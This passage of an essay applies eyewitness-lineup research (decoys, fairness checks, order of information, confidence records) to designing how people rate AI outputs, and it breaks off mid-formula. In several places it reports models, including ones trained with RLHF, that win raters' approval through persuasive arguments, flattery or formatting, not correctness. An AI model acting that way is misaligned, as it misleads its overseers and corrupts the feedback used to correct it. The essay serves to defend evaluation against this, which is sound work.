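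*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people prefer answers with such features. It examined 2,500 comparisons from a data set that developers use to train reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. When only one of two answers used a structure such as a list, human annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures may exaggerate the features' effect, because a person or model that organises an answer well may also get more of it right.

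To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). Lists seem to have been an exception, because the reward models strongly favoured them and their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of those pairs, so people must usually have liked lists too. A designer who can't match everything should probably match structure first. If a reward model selected the output under test, the other features need attention too, because the selection will have favoured them even if raters don't.

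If three decoys are made by copying the output under test and inserting a different mistake into each copy, raters can find the original without understanding any of it. Each decoy differs from the other three outputs where its mistake was inserted, while the output under test never differs from all the others at once. Raters could pick it out this way even if it was wrong to begin with. Decoys containing mistakes that a model made on its own, in separate attempts at the question, don't have this problem.

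Warning raters that every output may be wrong follows a standard police reform, but the evidence for it is weaker than that status suggests. In an experiment that Mickes and colleagues describe, suspect identifications were right 93% of the time whether or not witnesses were told that the culprit might be absent. A review of many experiments, which they also cite, suggests that the warning makes witnesses less willing to choose but no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. A similar warning will probably lead raters to approve fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones. That is a good trade when approving a faulty program would do serious harm, but a poor one when the developer mainly wants to avoid losing good answers.

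The case for a "none" option doesn't depend on that evidence. If all four outputs are wrong, a rater without the option cannot give the right answer. Wixted and Wells note that "none of the above" was the right answer in every mistaken identification that DNA testing has overturned.

A rater's choice of a decoy is worth recording as carefully as a choice of the output under test. Researchers who reviewed police files found that officers always recorded identifications of suspects but failed to record identifications of fillers. The unrecorded identifications were evidence, because witnesses choose fillers more often when the suspect is innocent. A developer would lose the same kind of evidence if it deleted every choice of a decoy as a careless mistake, since the rater may have chosen the decoy because the output under test was worse.

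### Testing the set on people who can't judge it

Before using a lineup, the police can check it by giving the witness's description to mock witnesses, who never saw the crime, and asking them to pick out the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, mock witnesses should pick the suspect about one time in six. Wixted and Wells report a check of 30 lineups from the Houston police study, in which 49 mock witnesses picked the suspect 18% of the time. This was close to the expected 17%, so the lineups were fair on average.

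The counterpart for ratings is a group of people who see only the surface of the outputs. The designer can scramble the letters so that the length, headings, lists and blocks of code stay visible but nobody can read the text. Each person then picks the output that looks most likely to be the best answer. Suppose 100 people look at a set of four and 55 pick the output under test. The usual measure of fairness is the lineup's functional size:

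$$\text{functional size} = \frac{\text{number of mock witnesses}}{\text{number who pick the suspect}} = \frac{100}{55} \approx 1.8$$

The set has four outputs but protects against a mistaken choice about as well as a fair set of two. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the set were fair, 100 people would choose the output under test between 17 and 33 times in about 95% of tests. The designer should look for what made that output stand out, fix it in all four outputs, and repeat the test with new people.

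Scrambled text hides an answer's tone, and tone can also make an answer stand out. So a second group could see the opening sentence of each output without the question.

Functional size can't detect duds, as Charman and colleagues point out, because it counts only choices of the suspect. Suppose 25 of the 100 people pick the output under test, and the three decoys are picked by 37, 36 and 2. The functional size is 4, but the third decoy is a dud and could inflate raters' confidence. The designer should check how many people pick each output and replace any decoy that hardly anyone picks. Someone who knows the subject should also read the decoys, since one that looks fine when scrambled may be absurd when readable.

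### Two earlier uses of lineups outside police work

Forensic scientists have already tried fillers on a task much like rating. An examiner normally compares a fingerprint from the crime scene with only the suspect's print. In *Forensic science testing*, Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013) proposed the filler-control method, in which the examiner also sees prints from people known to be innocent and doesn't know which print is the suspect's. They hoped it would reduce bias from other facts about the case, reveal error rates and curb overconfidence.

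Tests of the method have given mixed results. In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, novices judged prints after receiving other information about the case, and the fillers neutralised the effect of that information, as they had in an earlier study. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (Kukucka, Dror and colleagues, 2020) tested 43 experienced examiners. With fillers, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and more often called the evidence inconclusive. Errors were rare, but the fillers occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

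The most detailed results come from Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* In their study, 347 undergraduates each judged eight sets of fingerprints. In half the sets, the suspect's print matched the one from the crime scene. Some students compared the crime scene print with the suspect's print alone, and others saw the suspect's print among three fillers.

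| Result | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a guilty suspect's print | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Matched an innocent suspect's print | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Said "no match" when nothing matched | 64.3% | 26.7% |
| Right when matching the suspect with 91–100% confidence | 75.3% | 92.6% |

With fillers, confident matches to the suspect were more reliable, but "no match" verdicts were less reliable. When no print matched, students given fillers declared a match in 73% of the sets, about twice as often as the other students. Most of these mistaken matches were to fillers, which protected innocent suspects. The fillers also made the task harder. When filler choices were counted as errors, students' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with less than one point without fillers. Immediate feedback whenever they chose a filler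 did not improve their calibration over the eight sets. A smaller experiment with 105 forensic science students gave similar results, although the difference in accuracy at high confidence was not statistically significant.

If raters respond as these students did, decoys suit decisions in which a false approval is the main danger, such as whether to release a program that handles payments. They are less suitable when a project also needs to trust the rejections. As one remedy, Rath and colleagues suggest asking for a separate confidence rating on every sample, so that raters would judge the output under test directly even when they prefer a decoy.

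They also describe an untested alternative. A go-between gives the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair with a known answer, without saying which is which. For raters, this would mean judging one output at a time, with known wrong outputs mixed in. The rater would read one long program per task instead of four, with no duds beside it to inflate confidence. The known wrong outputs could still show how often raters approve faulty work. This seems the better design for long outputs, though a mistaken approval could no longer fall on a decoy, where it would do no harm.

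Statisticians also use lineups, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009 as a way to check whether a pattern in a graph is real. The analyst hides the graph of the real data among 19 graphs of simulated data that contain no pattern, and asks somebody who hasn't seen the data which one looks different. If there is no real pattern, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real graph, so a correct pick is evidence of a real pattern at the usual 5% significance level.

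The method works well partly because its fillers are easy to make. A computer can generate any number of graphs that are just like the real one except for the pattern in question. Nobody has a comparable way to generate answers that are just like a given answer except that they are wrong. Viewers in the graph test are also supposed to pick the graph that stands out, since that difference is what the analyst wants to detect, but an output in a rating task may stand out only because it is longer or better laid out. A designer can use the same arithmetic, but has to make sure that raters are choosing for correctness.

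### How similar decoys should be, and what they cost

Researchers agree that a suspect shouldn't stand out, but they disagree about how closely the fillers should resemble him. The National Academies recommend choosing fillers who match the witness's description of the culprit, because the description reflects what the witness remembers. The US National Institute of Justice gave police the same advice in 1999, but in 2017 Mickes and colleagues objected that the research didn't support it.

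Fillers who look too much like the suspect can make a lineup less accurate. Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017), in *The single lineup paradigm*, showed all witnesses the same suspect but varied which of two men they had seen on film, so that the suspect was guilty for some witnesses and innocent for others. Making the fillers more like the suspect reduced correct identifications but did little to protect him when he was innocent. This may be because fillers who resemble an innocent suspect don't especially resemble the culprit, and so don't attract witnesses who remember the culprit's face. An experiment in *Lineup fairness* also found that very similar fillers tended to lower accuracy. But a later test, *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, did not find the predicted benefit from less similar fillers. Its fillers matched the suspect only on general characteristics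 such as demographics, and the least similar ones may have made him stand out.

In a rating task, the question can serve the same purpose as the witness's description. Every decoy should look like a serious answer to the question, covering each part in the right form. It doesn't need to copy the method or wording of the output under test. If a question asks for a program that sorts customer records, a decoy can use a different sorting method, as long as it appears to work. A decoy's fault should matter to a user. If it fails only on an input nobody will ever enter, it is nearly as good as a right answer, and raters who choose it haven't made much of a mistake.

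Good decoys can take a lot of expert time. A project testing 200 outputs with three decoys each needs 600 decoys, and an expert who spends 20 minutes confirming the faults in each one would need 200 hours. Automatic tests can do much of this checking for programs, but not for legal advice. Decoys are also harder to find when models are better. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time needs about 60 attempts to produce three wrong answers, and one that gets it right 99% of the time needs about 300. The matching rule multiplies those numbers because it requires selecting the most appealing of many wrong answers.

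Developers can save money by using decoys only where they matter most. The second experiment in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* suggests that decoys can still be effective when laboratories use them only to verify an earlier decision. A developer could have a first rater judge each output on its own, then send only the approved outputs that will affect a release to a second rater, who would see them among decoys.

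## Keeping the model's arguments out of the first judgement

AI outputs often come with arguments for accepting them. For example, a coding model may deliver a program with a message explaining how it found the bug and why the repair is safe. Suspects in a lineup don't argue their case to the witness, and no lineup reform corresponds exactly to withholding the model's message from the rater. The closest concern in the eyewitness research is suggestion before the lineup, when an officer's remark influences the witness.

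Wixted and Wells give the example of an investigator who tells a witness that the police have caught the culprit and just need someone to pick him out. Such a hint weakens a later warning that the culprit may not be in the lineup. In a 2012 experiment by Deah Quinlivan and colleagues, telling witnesses that they would surely be able to pick the culprit largely cancelled the warning's benefit.

The remark also mentioned how closely the witness had paid attention, so Quinlivan, Wells and colleagues (2017) tested the two parts separately with 211 people in *The Effects of Pre-admonition Suggestions on Eyewitnesses' Choosing Rates*. Encouraging witnesses to pick somebody increased mistaken identifications, even though everyone heard the warning afterwards. The comment about attention affected only how witnesses later described their experience of the crime.

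Rating pages often carry a notice such as "AI answers may contain mistakes". If raters respond as these witnesses did, the notice will have little effect once they have read a persuasive argument. It is probably better to have raters judge first and read the argument later.

### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a procedure for this, called sequential unmasking. A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed it for DNA laboratories. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the findings before learning the suspect's DNA profile, which might otherwise influence how the analyst reads an unclear sample.

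Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the idea to expert decisions in general. They point out that people can reach different decisions from the same information when they see it in a different order. Their framework orders information by how objective it is, how relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the American forensic research centre CSAFE, describes a worksheet that laboratories can use to do this.

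A designer can sort the material around an AI output in the same way. If the output is a program, the results of an automatic test are objective and relevant, so the rater can see them early. The model's explanation of its method is relevant but could bias the rater, so it should come later. A line such as "I have checked this carefully" adds almost nothing and can stay hidden. If raters can chat with the model, the chat should also come later, because the model may agree with whatever they say.

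Order changes decisions, but this particular order may not improve them. Whether it does depends on what raters can work out for themselves and how good the model's arguments are.

### Four ways to show an output

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The rater answers the question before seeing any output | The rater's own answer, from both the output and the argument | The most time, and raters can't do it for work beyond their ability |
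| The rater sees the answer without its argument | The verdict from the argument, though not from the answer itself | Any help the argument would give in understanding the work |
| Staged reveal: the rater gives a verdict, reads the argument, then gives a second verdict | The first verdict, with a record of what the argument changed | Two verdicts for every item |
| The rater sees arguments for opposing answers | The verdict from a one-sided case | A capable opponent for every output, and more reading |

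Having raters write their own answer before seeing the model's gives the record of what they know that is least influenced by the model, but it can take as long as doing the model's job. More quickly, the rater could write down only what a good answer must contain. For example, before opening a program that merges two customer lists, the rater might note what should happen to duplicate names and blank addresses, then check the program against those notes.

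Hiding the model's argument is easy when it sits in a separate message, but impossible when the rater has to judge the argument itself, as with a mathematical proof or a legal brief. In those cases the designer can remove only the claims that promote the argument, such as an opening statement that the proof is complete and rigorous. An output can also persuade without any argument, and none of these designs prevents that.

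A staged reveal is the most informative of the four, because the designer gets a verdict made without the argument and can also see how the argument affected the rater. However, the first verdict may affect the second, since people can be slow to give up an answer they have committed to.

### One-sided advice and debate

In the first experiments with opposing arguments, the arguments did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to read long stories, mostly science fiction, and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question about them. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. In some tasks they had only the story, which was far too long to read in that time. In others they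 also had short extracts chosen by the writers, or both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about equally well with and without arguments.

Two later studies had better results. In both, the judges could not read the story at all and relied on advisers who had. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers, many of them from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of cases when two advisers argued against each other, and in 74% when they had a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. When the single adviser defended the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40%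 of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the advisers and people as the judges. The judges got 60% of the questions right when they saw no arguments, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Khan and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models as judges, and varied how persuasive the advisers were by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. A more persuasive single adviser made these judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Human raters may respond differently, but the result is worrying for a developer whose model has learned to win approval and whose raters see only that model's arguments.

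It isn't clear why Parrish's judges gained nothing. They worked in a hurry, whereas Michael's could question the advisers for several rounds. But Khan's judges were just as accurate reading a finished debate as when they could ask questions, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. Training may have mattered more, since Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase.

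In both successful studies, software also marked which quotations really came from the story, so judges had some facts that neither side could invent. One of the two answers was always right. In a real rating task both may be wrong, so raters who read a debate still need a way to reject both.

### Recent experiments with AI explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used a procedure very close to a staged reveal. Participants predicted from a student's records whether the student would drop out of university. They then saw the AI's suggestion, with an explanation in most groups, and predicted again. Among the 283 people in the analysis, 65.5% of first predictions and 72.3% of final predictions were correct.

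People would have done as well by ignoring the records and copying the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%). When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. The published figures imply that the advice corrected about 12 errors and overturned about five correct choices in every 100 judgments.

Written explanations raised the odds that people would switch answers to about 6.5 times the odds when the AI gave no explanation. With these explanations, people with no experience of AI switched in 77% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Experienced users were more discriminating, switching in 51% of disagreements when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

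People also read selectively, spending about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first choice. Spillner and colleagues tested attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation. The AI had agreed with everyone in that case, and 87% of people missed the instruction. Raters who already like an output may also skim the argument for it and miss a mistake that would have changed their minds.

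In other recent experiments, explanations changed people's behaviour or opinions more than their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covers 6,400 trials with census and student data, people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not detectably change. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people assessed claims with an AI's help. They rated its explanations as helpful, but the explanations made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice. Designers should therefore not rely on raters' opinions of whether a model's arguments help them.

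A fourth study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found a large benefit from showing people the model's explanation. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time on its own. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its explanation. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. The reported statistics imply only about 20 people in each group, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

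The type of question may explain the contrast. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone predicting whether a student will drop out can read that the AI gave low grades the most weight, but cannot check whether that weight was right.

### Counting both kinds of switch

Suppose a designer runs a staged reveal on 200 known-answer items, tasks whose correct verdict the designer knows but the raters don't. The raters judge 120 correctly at first. After reading the model's argument, they correct 30 of their errors and change 42 of their correct judgments to wrong ones.

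| | Right after the argument | Wrong after the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 78 | 42 | 120 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, a net loss of 12 correct verdicts. A designer who counted only corrections would call the argument a success because it fixed 30 of 80 errors. Looking only at the totals might suggest that the argument hardly mattered, although it changed 72 verdicts.

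It also helps to turn the two counts into rates:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{30}{80} = 37.5\% \qquad \text{overturning rate} = \frac{42}{120} = 35\%$$

The argument led raters to change right verdicts at almost the same rate as wrong ones, so it gave them very little help in telling the two apart. Total accuracy can hide this. If the raters had begun with 80 right verdicts and 120 wrong ones, the same two rates would have produced 45 corrections and 28 reversals. Accuracy would have risen from 40% to about 49% because there were more errors to correct, even though the argument was no better.

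With 200 items, chance could also explain the fall. If the argument were equally likely to cause either kind of switch, then

$$z = \frac{42 - 30}{\sqrt{42 + 30}} \approx 1.4,$$

and a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. The designer would need several hundred more items to be confident that the argument did harm.

The two kinds of switch may also have different consequences. A model's argument normally supports its own output, so most switches will be from rejection to approval. If all of them were, raters would have first rejected and then approved 42 faulty outputs (the reversals) and 30 good ones (the corrections). On these numbers, showing the argument is worthwhile only if rejecting a good output is more than 1.4 times as harmful as approving a faulty one.

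### When raters cannot judge without the explanation

The main objection to hiding arguments is that raters often can't judge hard work without them. The experiments support this objection. Khan's judges improved from 60% to 78% with a single adviser, even though that adviser defended a wrong answer half the time. In the LSAT study, hiding the explanation would have lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points.

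A first verdict also has little value when the rater has nothing to base it on. Michael's judges recorded how likely they thought each answer was before the advisers began. In 91% of the debates they put both answers between 45% and 55%, as one would expect from people who hadn't read the story. A staged reveal would waste time in that situation, because almost every later change of mind would start from a guess.

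Raters may need the model's evidence more than its argument. The judges in Parrish's study did better when they had extracts from the story, but did no better still when the writers also explained what the extracts proved. A designer can show raters the evidence first, such as the passages a summary relies on or a program's test results, and withhold the model's interpretation until they have given a first verdict.

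*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives some support for this approach. Its explanations quoted the relevant evidence and set out how each part supported the AI's verdict. People who read them followed wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that general summaries could mislead people. The paper also warns that an explanation could be very persuasive if it included only evidence that favoured the AI's verdict.

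The single advisers in Michael's study show that this danger is real. They filled more of their allowance with genuine quotations than the debaters did, yet they deceived judges 40% of the time when defending the wrong answer. In about half of the sessions that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. So raters should not have to rely only on evidence selected by the model under test. They should be able to search the full source or run their own tests, and a second model could look for evidence against the output.

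A staged reveal that shows the evidence before the model's arguments seems the best default for work that raters can partly judge alone. If their first verdicts on items with known answers are no better than guesses, the designer should give them better tools or find raters who know the subject. If neither is possible, a debate is safer than one-sided advice.

### Whether accuracy gained by deferring should count

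Eyewitness researchers have had a similar argument about their own reforms. In his 2012 review, *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform*, the psychologist Steven Clark found that, with one exception, every reform that reduced false identifications also reduced correct ones. In slides for a talk of the same title, he gives average figures for warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent. With the warning, the share of guilty suspects picked fell from 59% to 50%, and the share of innocent suspects picked fell from 15% to 9%. In 1,000 lineups, half of them with a guilty suspect, the warning would prevent 30 false identifications and lose 45 correct ones.

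Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reforms*, replied that the lost identifications were not a real drawback. They called an identification illegitimate if the witness picked the guilty man because an officer hinted at him, since that choice isn't evidence from the witness's memory and the police had no right to it.

Clark (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, answers that this dismissal relies on an outdated theory of memory. According to that theory, suggestive procedures lead witnesses to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, while reforms make them pick only someone they recognise, so the only correct identifications lost should be lucky guesses. Clark instead treats recognition as a matter of degree. A witness picks someone when the match feels strong enough, and a warning makes the witness require a stronger match. Some of the lost identifications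 would then come from real but weaker memories.

In *Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, Accuracy, and Eyewitness Identification*, Clark, Moreland and Larson (2018) call a truly independent memory an idealised fiction, because what people remember always depends partly on the cues they get, including the wording of the question. They think researchers should ask how an interviewer influenced the witness, since some influence is unavoidable.

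In an experiment described in Clark's slides, he and his colleagues trained lineup administrators to steer witnesses. If a witness mentioned the suspect, the administrator immediately counted this as an identification. If a witness mentioned a filler, the administrator asked whether that was really the person or only somebody similar. Correct identifications rose from 36% to 78%, and false ones from 14% to 36%. Discriminability (d′), which measures how well witnesses separate guilty suspects from innocent ones regardless of how willing they are to choose someone, rose from 0.72 to 1.13.

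Clark says he isn't recommending this, and the figures also give reason for caution. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, 72% of identifications made without steering would be right, compared with 68% of those made with it. Steered witnesses were better overall at separating guilty from innocent suspects, but they chose someone so much more often that each identification was slightly less trustworthy.

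Clark's view fits raters better in one respect. A rater who has checked the model's argument has evidence of their own, as with the proof discussed earlier, so it would be a mistake to discard their verdict because the model prompted it. But Wells, Steblay and Dysart are right about a rater who approves a program only because the explanation sounded expert, since that rater is just repeating the model's opinion.

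Whether to count a verdict that defers to the model depends on what the developer wants it for. It should not count if the aim is to measure or train the model. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right and it generates a defence of every one. A rater who always gives in will be right 60% of the time and will approve every wrong output. These verdicts won't show the developer which outputs are wrong, and training on them will reward the model for sounding right.

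If the aim is to choose well, for example between two repairs, following the model can be sensible. The developer then needs separate evidence of how reliable the model is on that kind of problem, and should record the decision as the model's rather than as one that a person independently confirmed.

Comparing raters' accuracy with that of the model alone helps to show whether they deferred to it or used its explanations to judge its answers. Spillner's participants ended up about as accurate as the AI that advised them, so their improvement could have come largely from deferring to it. The LSAT participants reached 72.5% accuracy with a model that was right 60% of the time. They could not have done that by copying its answers, so they must have used the explanations to reject some of its mistakes.

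A designer can also check individual changes of mind by asking any rater who switches after reading the argument to name the decisive fact or step. A second rater, who doesn't see the argument, then checks that fact or step against the output. If the second rater also reaches the new verdict, the first probably had a good reason to switch.

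## Recording confidence immediately

A designer who asks raters for a second verdict after they have read the model's argument also needs to know how sure they were of the first. Asking later doesn't work, because people can misremember how sure they were, as Jennifer Thompson did.

### Why the first statement counts most

Wixted and Wells treat a witness's confidence as a reliable sign of accuracy only at the first identification. Comments from other people can raise it afterwards. Seeing a lineup also leaves a memory of every face in it, so the suspect will look more familiar next time even if he is innocent. For this reason, *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) argues against any second test with the same witness and suspect, including the usual one in court.

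The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes the case of a man named Flores. A witness rejected the lineup, but by the trial she had no doubt that he was the man she had seen. The jury convicted him, and in 2021 he was on death row. Such reversals seem common among known wrongful convictions. *The Psychology of Lineup Rejections in Eyewitness Identification* (Yilmaz, 2024) cites 208 eyewitness cases in the American registry of exonerations with information about the first identification. In 190 of them, a witness had at first rejected a lineup containing the innocent person they later identified.

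These cases show why the 2020 recommendations include taking a confidence statement even after a rejection. Without one, the police have no record of how firmly a witness said "he isn't there". Raters' rejections are evidence too, so their confidence in them is also worth recording. Asking about confidence only after approvals would also make rejecting quicker, and a rater in a hurry may come to prefer it.

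### Confidence in a rejection

Dutch police guidelines tell officers not to ask witnesses how confident they are, and three Dutch experiments had seemed to support that advice. Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023) point out that all three had analysed identifications and rejections together, in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*. In their own experiment, 293 people watched a film of a stolen wallet and then saw a lineup. Confidence was strongly related to accuracy among people who picked somebody, but only weakly among those who rejected the lineup. A designer who calculates one correlation between confidence and accuracy for all verdicts could make the same mistake and conclude that raters' confidence doesn't predict their accuracy.

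One proposed reason is that a witness who picks someone is judging one face, while a witness who rejects the lineup is judging six and has to give a single confidence rating for all of them. *The Reveal Procedure* (Yilmaz, Lebensfeld and Wilson, 2022) tested this explanation in three experiments with 3,346 people. Everyone watched a video of a man painting graffiti and then saw a lineup. Some of those who rejected the lineup just rated their confidence in that decision. The others saw the suspect's photograph again and rated their confidence that he was not the culprit.

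With six-person lineups, rejections made with at least 90% confidence were 83% accurate for the general question and 94% accurate for the question about one face. A repeat of the experiment gave 83% and 93%. With nine-person lineups, the figures were 87% and 89%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In all three experiments, the question about one face also produced more confident rejections of innocent suspects, with no detectable increase for guilty ones.

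That explanation may be wrong. When Yilmaz later fitted mathematical models to several sets of lineup data, confidence in a rejection seemed to depend on the face that best matched the witness's memory, as it does in an identification, rather than on an average of all the faces. She suggests that how informative this confidence is depends on the witness's willingness to choose. Witnesses who choose readily reject a lineup only when every face is a poor match, so their rejections differ little and their confidence can't tell us much. Reluctant witnesses also reject lineups that contain a fairly good match, and their confidence can distinguish these from lineups with only poor matches. Her experiments supported this, though the effect was small when she tried to change people's willingness through instructions. If this holds for raters, a strict standard for approval will make their confidence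 in rejections more informative.

A rater who clicks "none is acceptable" should therefore answer a separate question about each output, such as "How sure are you that output B is not acceptable?" Suppose the answers for four outputs are 95%, 55%, 99% and 90%. A single rating of 85% for the whole set would have hidden the doubt about B. The page has to show this question for all four outputs, because showing it only for the output under test would reveal which one that is. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for police who use double-blind lineups, but they did not test it.

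It seems safer to ask raters for a choice first and to collect a separate rating for each output only after they answer "none". Skipping the choice and rating every output in every set might seem simpler, and Sauer, Palmer and Brewer call such ratings a promising alternative for lineups in *Mock-Juror Evaluations of Traditional and Ratings-Based Eyewitness Identification Evidence*. However, *A rate-them-all lineup procedure increases information but reduces discriminability* (2025) reports that witnesses gave the police more information but became worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones.

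### Asking the same person twice

Developers sometimes show a rater the same item again to check the first verdict. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, tested a similar practice with eyewitnesses. In two online experiments, 1,474 people watched a film of a laptop theft and then saw the same six photographs twice, one to five days apart, with the order changed the second time. Nobody told them whether their first answer was right.

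The share of people who picked somebody rose the second time, from 59% to 71% in one experiment and from 67% to 79% in the other, but people identified the culprit no more often. The faces had probably become familiar, and some people may have mistaken that familiarity for a memory of the theft.

People also stuck to their answers. About two-thirds of those who wrongly picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup repeated their choice. In the second experiment, choosers repeated their choice 67.6% of the time when the culprit was in the lineup and 67.2% when he wasn't, so consistency didn't indicate that he had been there. In the first experiment, the two rates differed by about eight percentage points. Choosers who had been at least 90% confident repeated their decision most often, 89% of the time.

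The results for confidence were more reassuring. People who made the same choice twice were about as confident the second time, while those who rejected both lineups became about nine points less confident. Identifications made with at least 90% confidence were right 86–96% of the time in the first lineup and 83–93% in the second. Repeating a lineup without comments from anyone apparently does little to reduce the accuracy of high-confidence identifications, although Lin and colleagues used only one film and nearly the same faces throughout.

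Unlike these witnesses, a rater may find new evidence on a second look. But a rater who approves an output a second time may only be remembering the first verdict, so a designer who wants an independent check should use a different rater. A rater also should not see the same decoy twice on the same question. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which witnesses identified the culprit 76% of the time when all the fillers were new, but 42% when one filler was a man they had already seen in another lineup.

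### Collecting and storing the rating

"Immediately" means immediately after the verdict. Raters can take as long as they need to read an output or run a program before they decide. The procedure after that is short:

1. Ask for confidence on the same screen as the verdict, and ask after every verdict, including "none is acceptable". Leave the scale blank, because a slider that starts at 80% suggests an answer.
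2. Lock and time-stamp both answers when the rater submits them, before any discussion and before the page shows further material.
3. Let raters change their minds, but save each revision as a new entry beside the old one.
4. Record what the rater saw or did between entries.

The record for one program might look like this:

| Time | Verdict | Confidence | New since the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
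| 10:04 | Correct | 60% | |
| 10:11 | Correct | 90% | The rater read the model's explanation |
| 10:40 | Incorrect | 95% | The rater ran a test, and the program failed |

The earliest and latest entries are both useful, for different purposes. A database that kept only the latest entry would contain a confident and correct rejection, which is the best verdict to act on, but it would have no record that the explanation raised confidence in a wrong approval from 60% to 90%. A database that followed the police rule and kept only the earliest entry would lose the test result.

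According to the National Academies, critics of relying on witnesses' confidence object that courts often can't tell how good the conditions were in a given case, partly because nobody knows exactly what the police did. That objection should be much weaker for ratings of AI outputs, because software can log what each rater saw.

### Numbers, words and graded preferences

Some American policy recommendations ask police to take confidence statements in the witness's own words. Smalarz, Yang and Wells (2021), in *Eyewitnesses' free-report verbal confidence statements are diagnostic of accuracy*, compared such statements with numerical ones and found that the words also help to distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Witnesses can give a reason in words as well as a degree of certainty, but somebody has to interpret what they say, and readers can disagree about what percentage "pretty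 sure" means.

The reasons may be useful in themselves. Sauerland and colleagues describe an experiment in which witnesses' confidence predicted their accuracy unless they justified their choice by saying something like "He looks familiar." Those witnesses tended to be overconfident. Similarly, a rater who writes "this reads like a good answer" may be more prone to overconfidence than one who writes "it handles the empty list correctly." For most projects, a number with a one-line reason is probably best. The number allows comparison between raters, and the reason helps decide how far to trust it.

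The National Academies describe a laboratory study by Chad Dodson and colleagues in which confident identifications were far more likely to be wrong when the witness had scored poorly on a test of face recognition. If raters are similar, 90% confidence from someone who does badly on items with known answers deserves less weight than 90% from someone who does well, so the designer should store a rater code with every rating.

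Many comparison tasks don't ask how confident raters are, only whether one output is "slightly better" or "much better". This mixes certainty with the size of the difference. If two summaries are identical except that one misspells a name, a rater can be certain that the other is slightly better. If one of two long proofs contains a fatal error, a rater who suspects which one but isn't sure may also click "slightly better".

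Suppose a project collects 100 "slightly better" verdicts, 50 about spelling mistakes and 50 about proofs. If raters are right 98% of the time about the spelling mistakes and 60% of the time about the proofs, the verdicts are right 79% of the time overall, which is too low for the spelling mistakes and too high for the proofs. The designer can avoid this by asking raters which output is better and how sure they are, and then asking separately how much the difference would matter to a user.

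### Paying for honest confidence

Pay can give raters a reason to misstate their confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained with RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs that people are predicted to approve. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. A right verdict earned $9 if the student claimed 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and an unsure answer always earned $2.

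If a student has probability $p$ of being right, the expected pay is:

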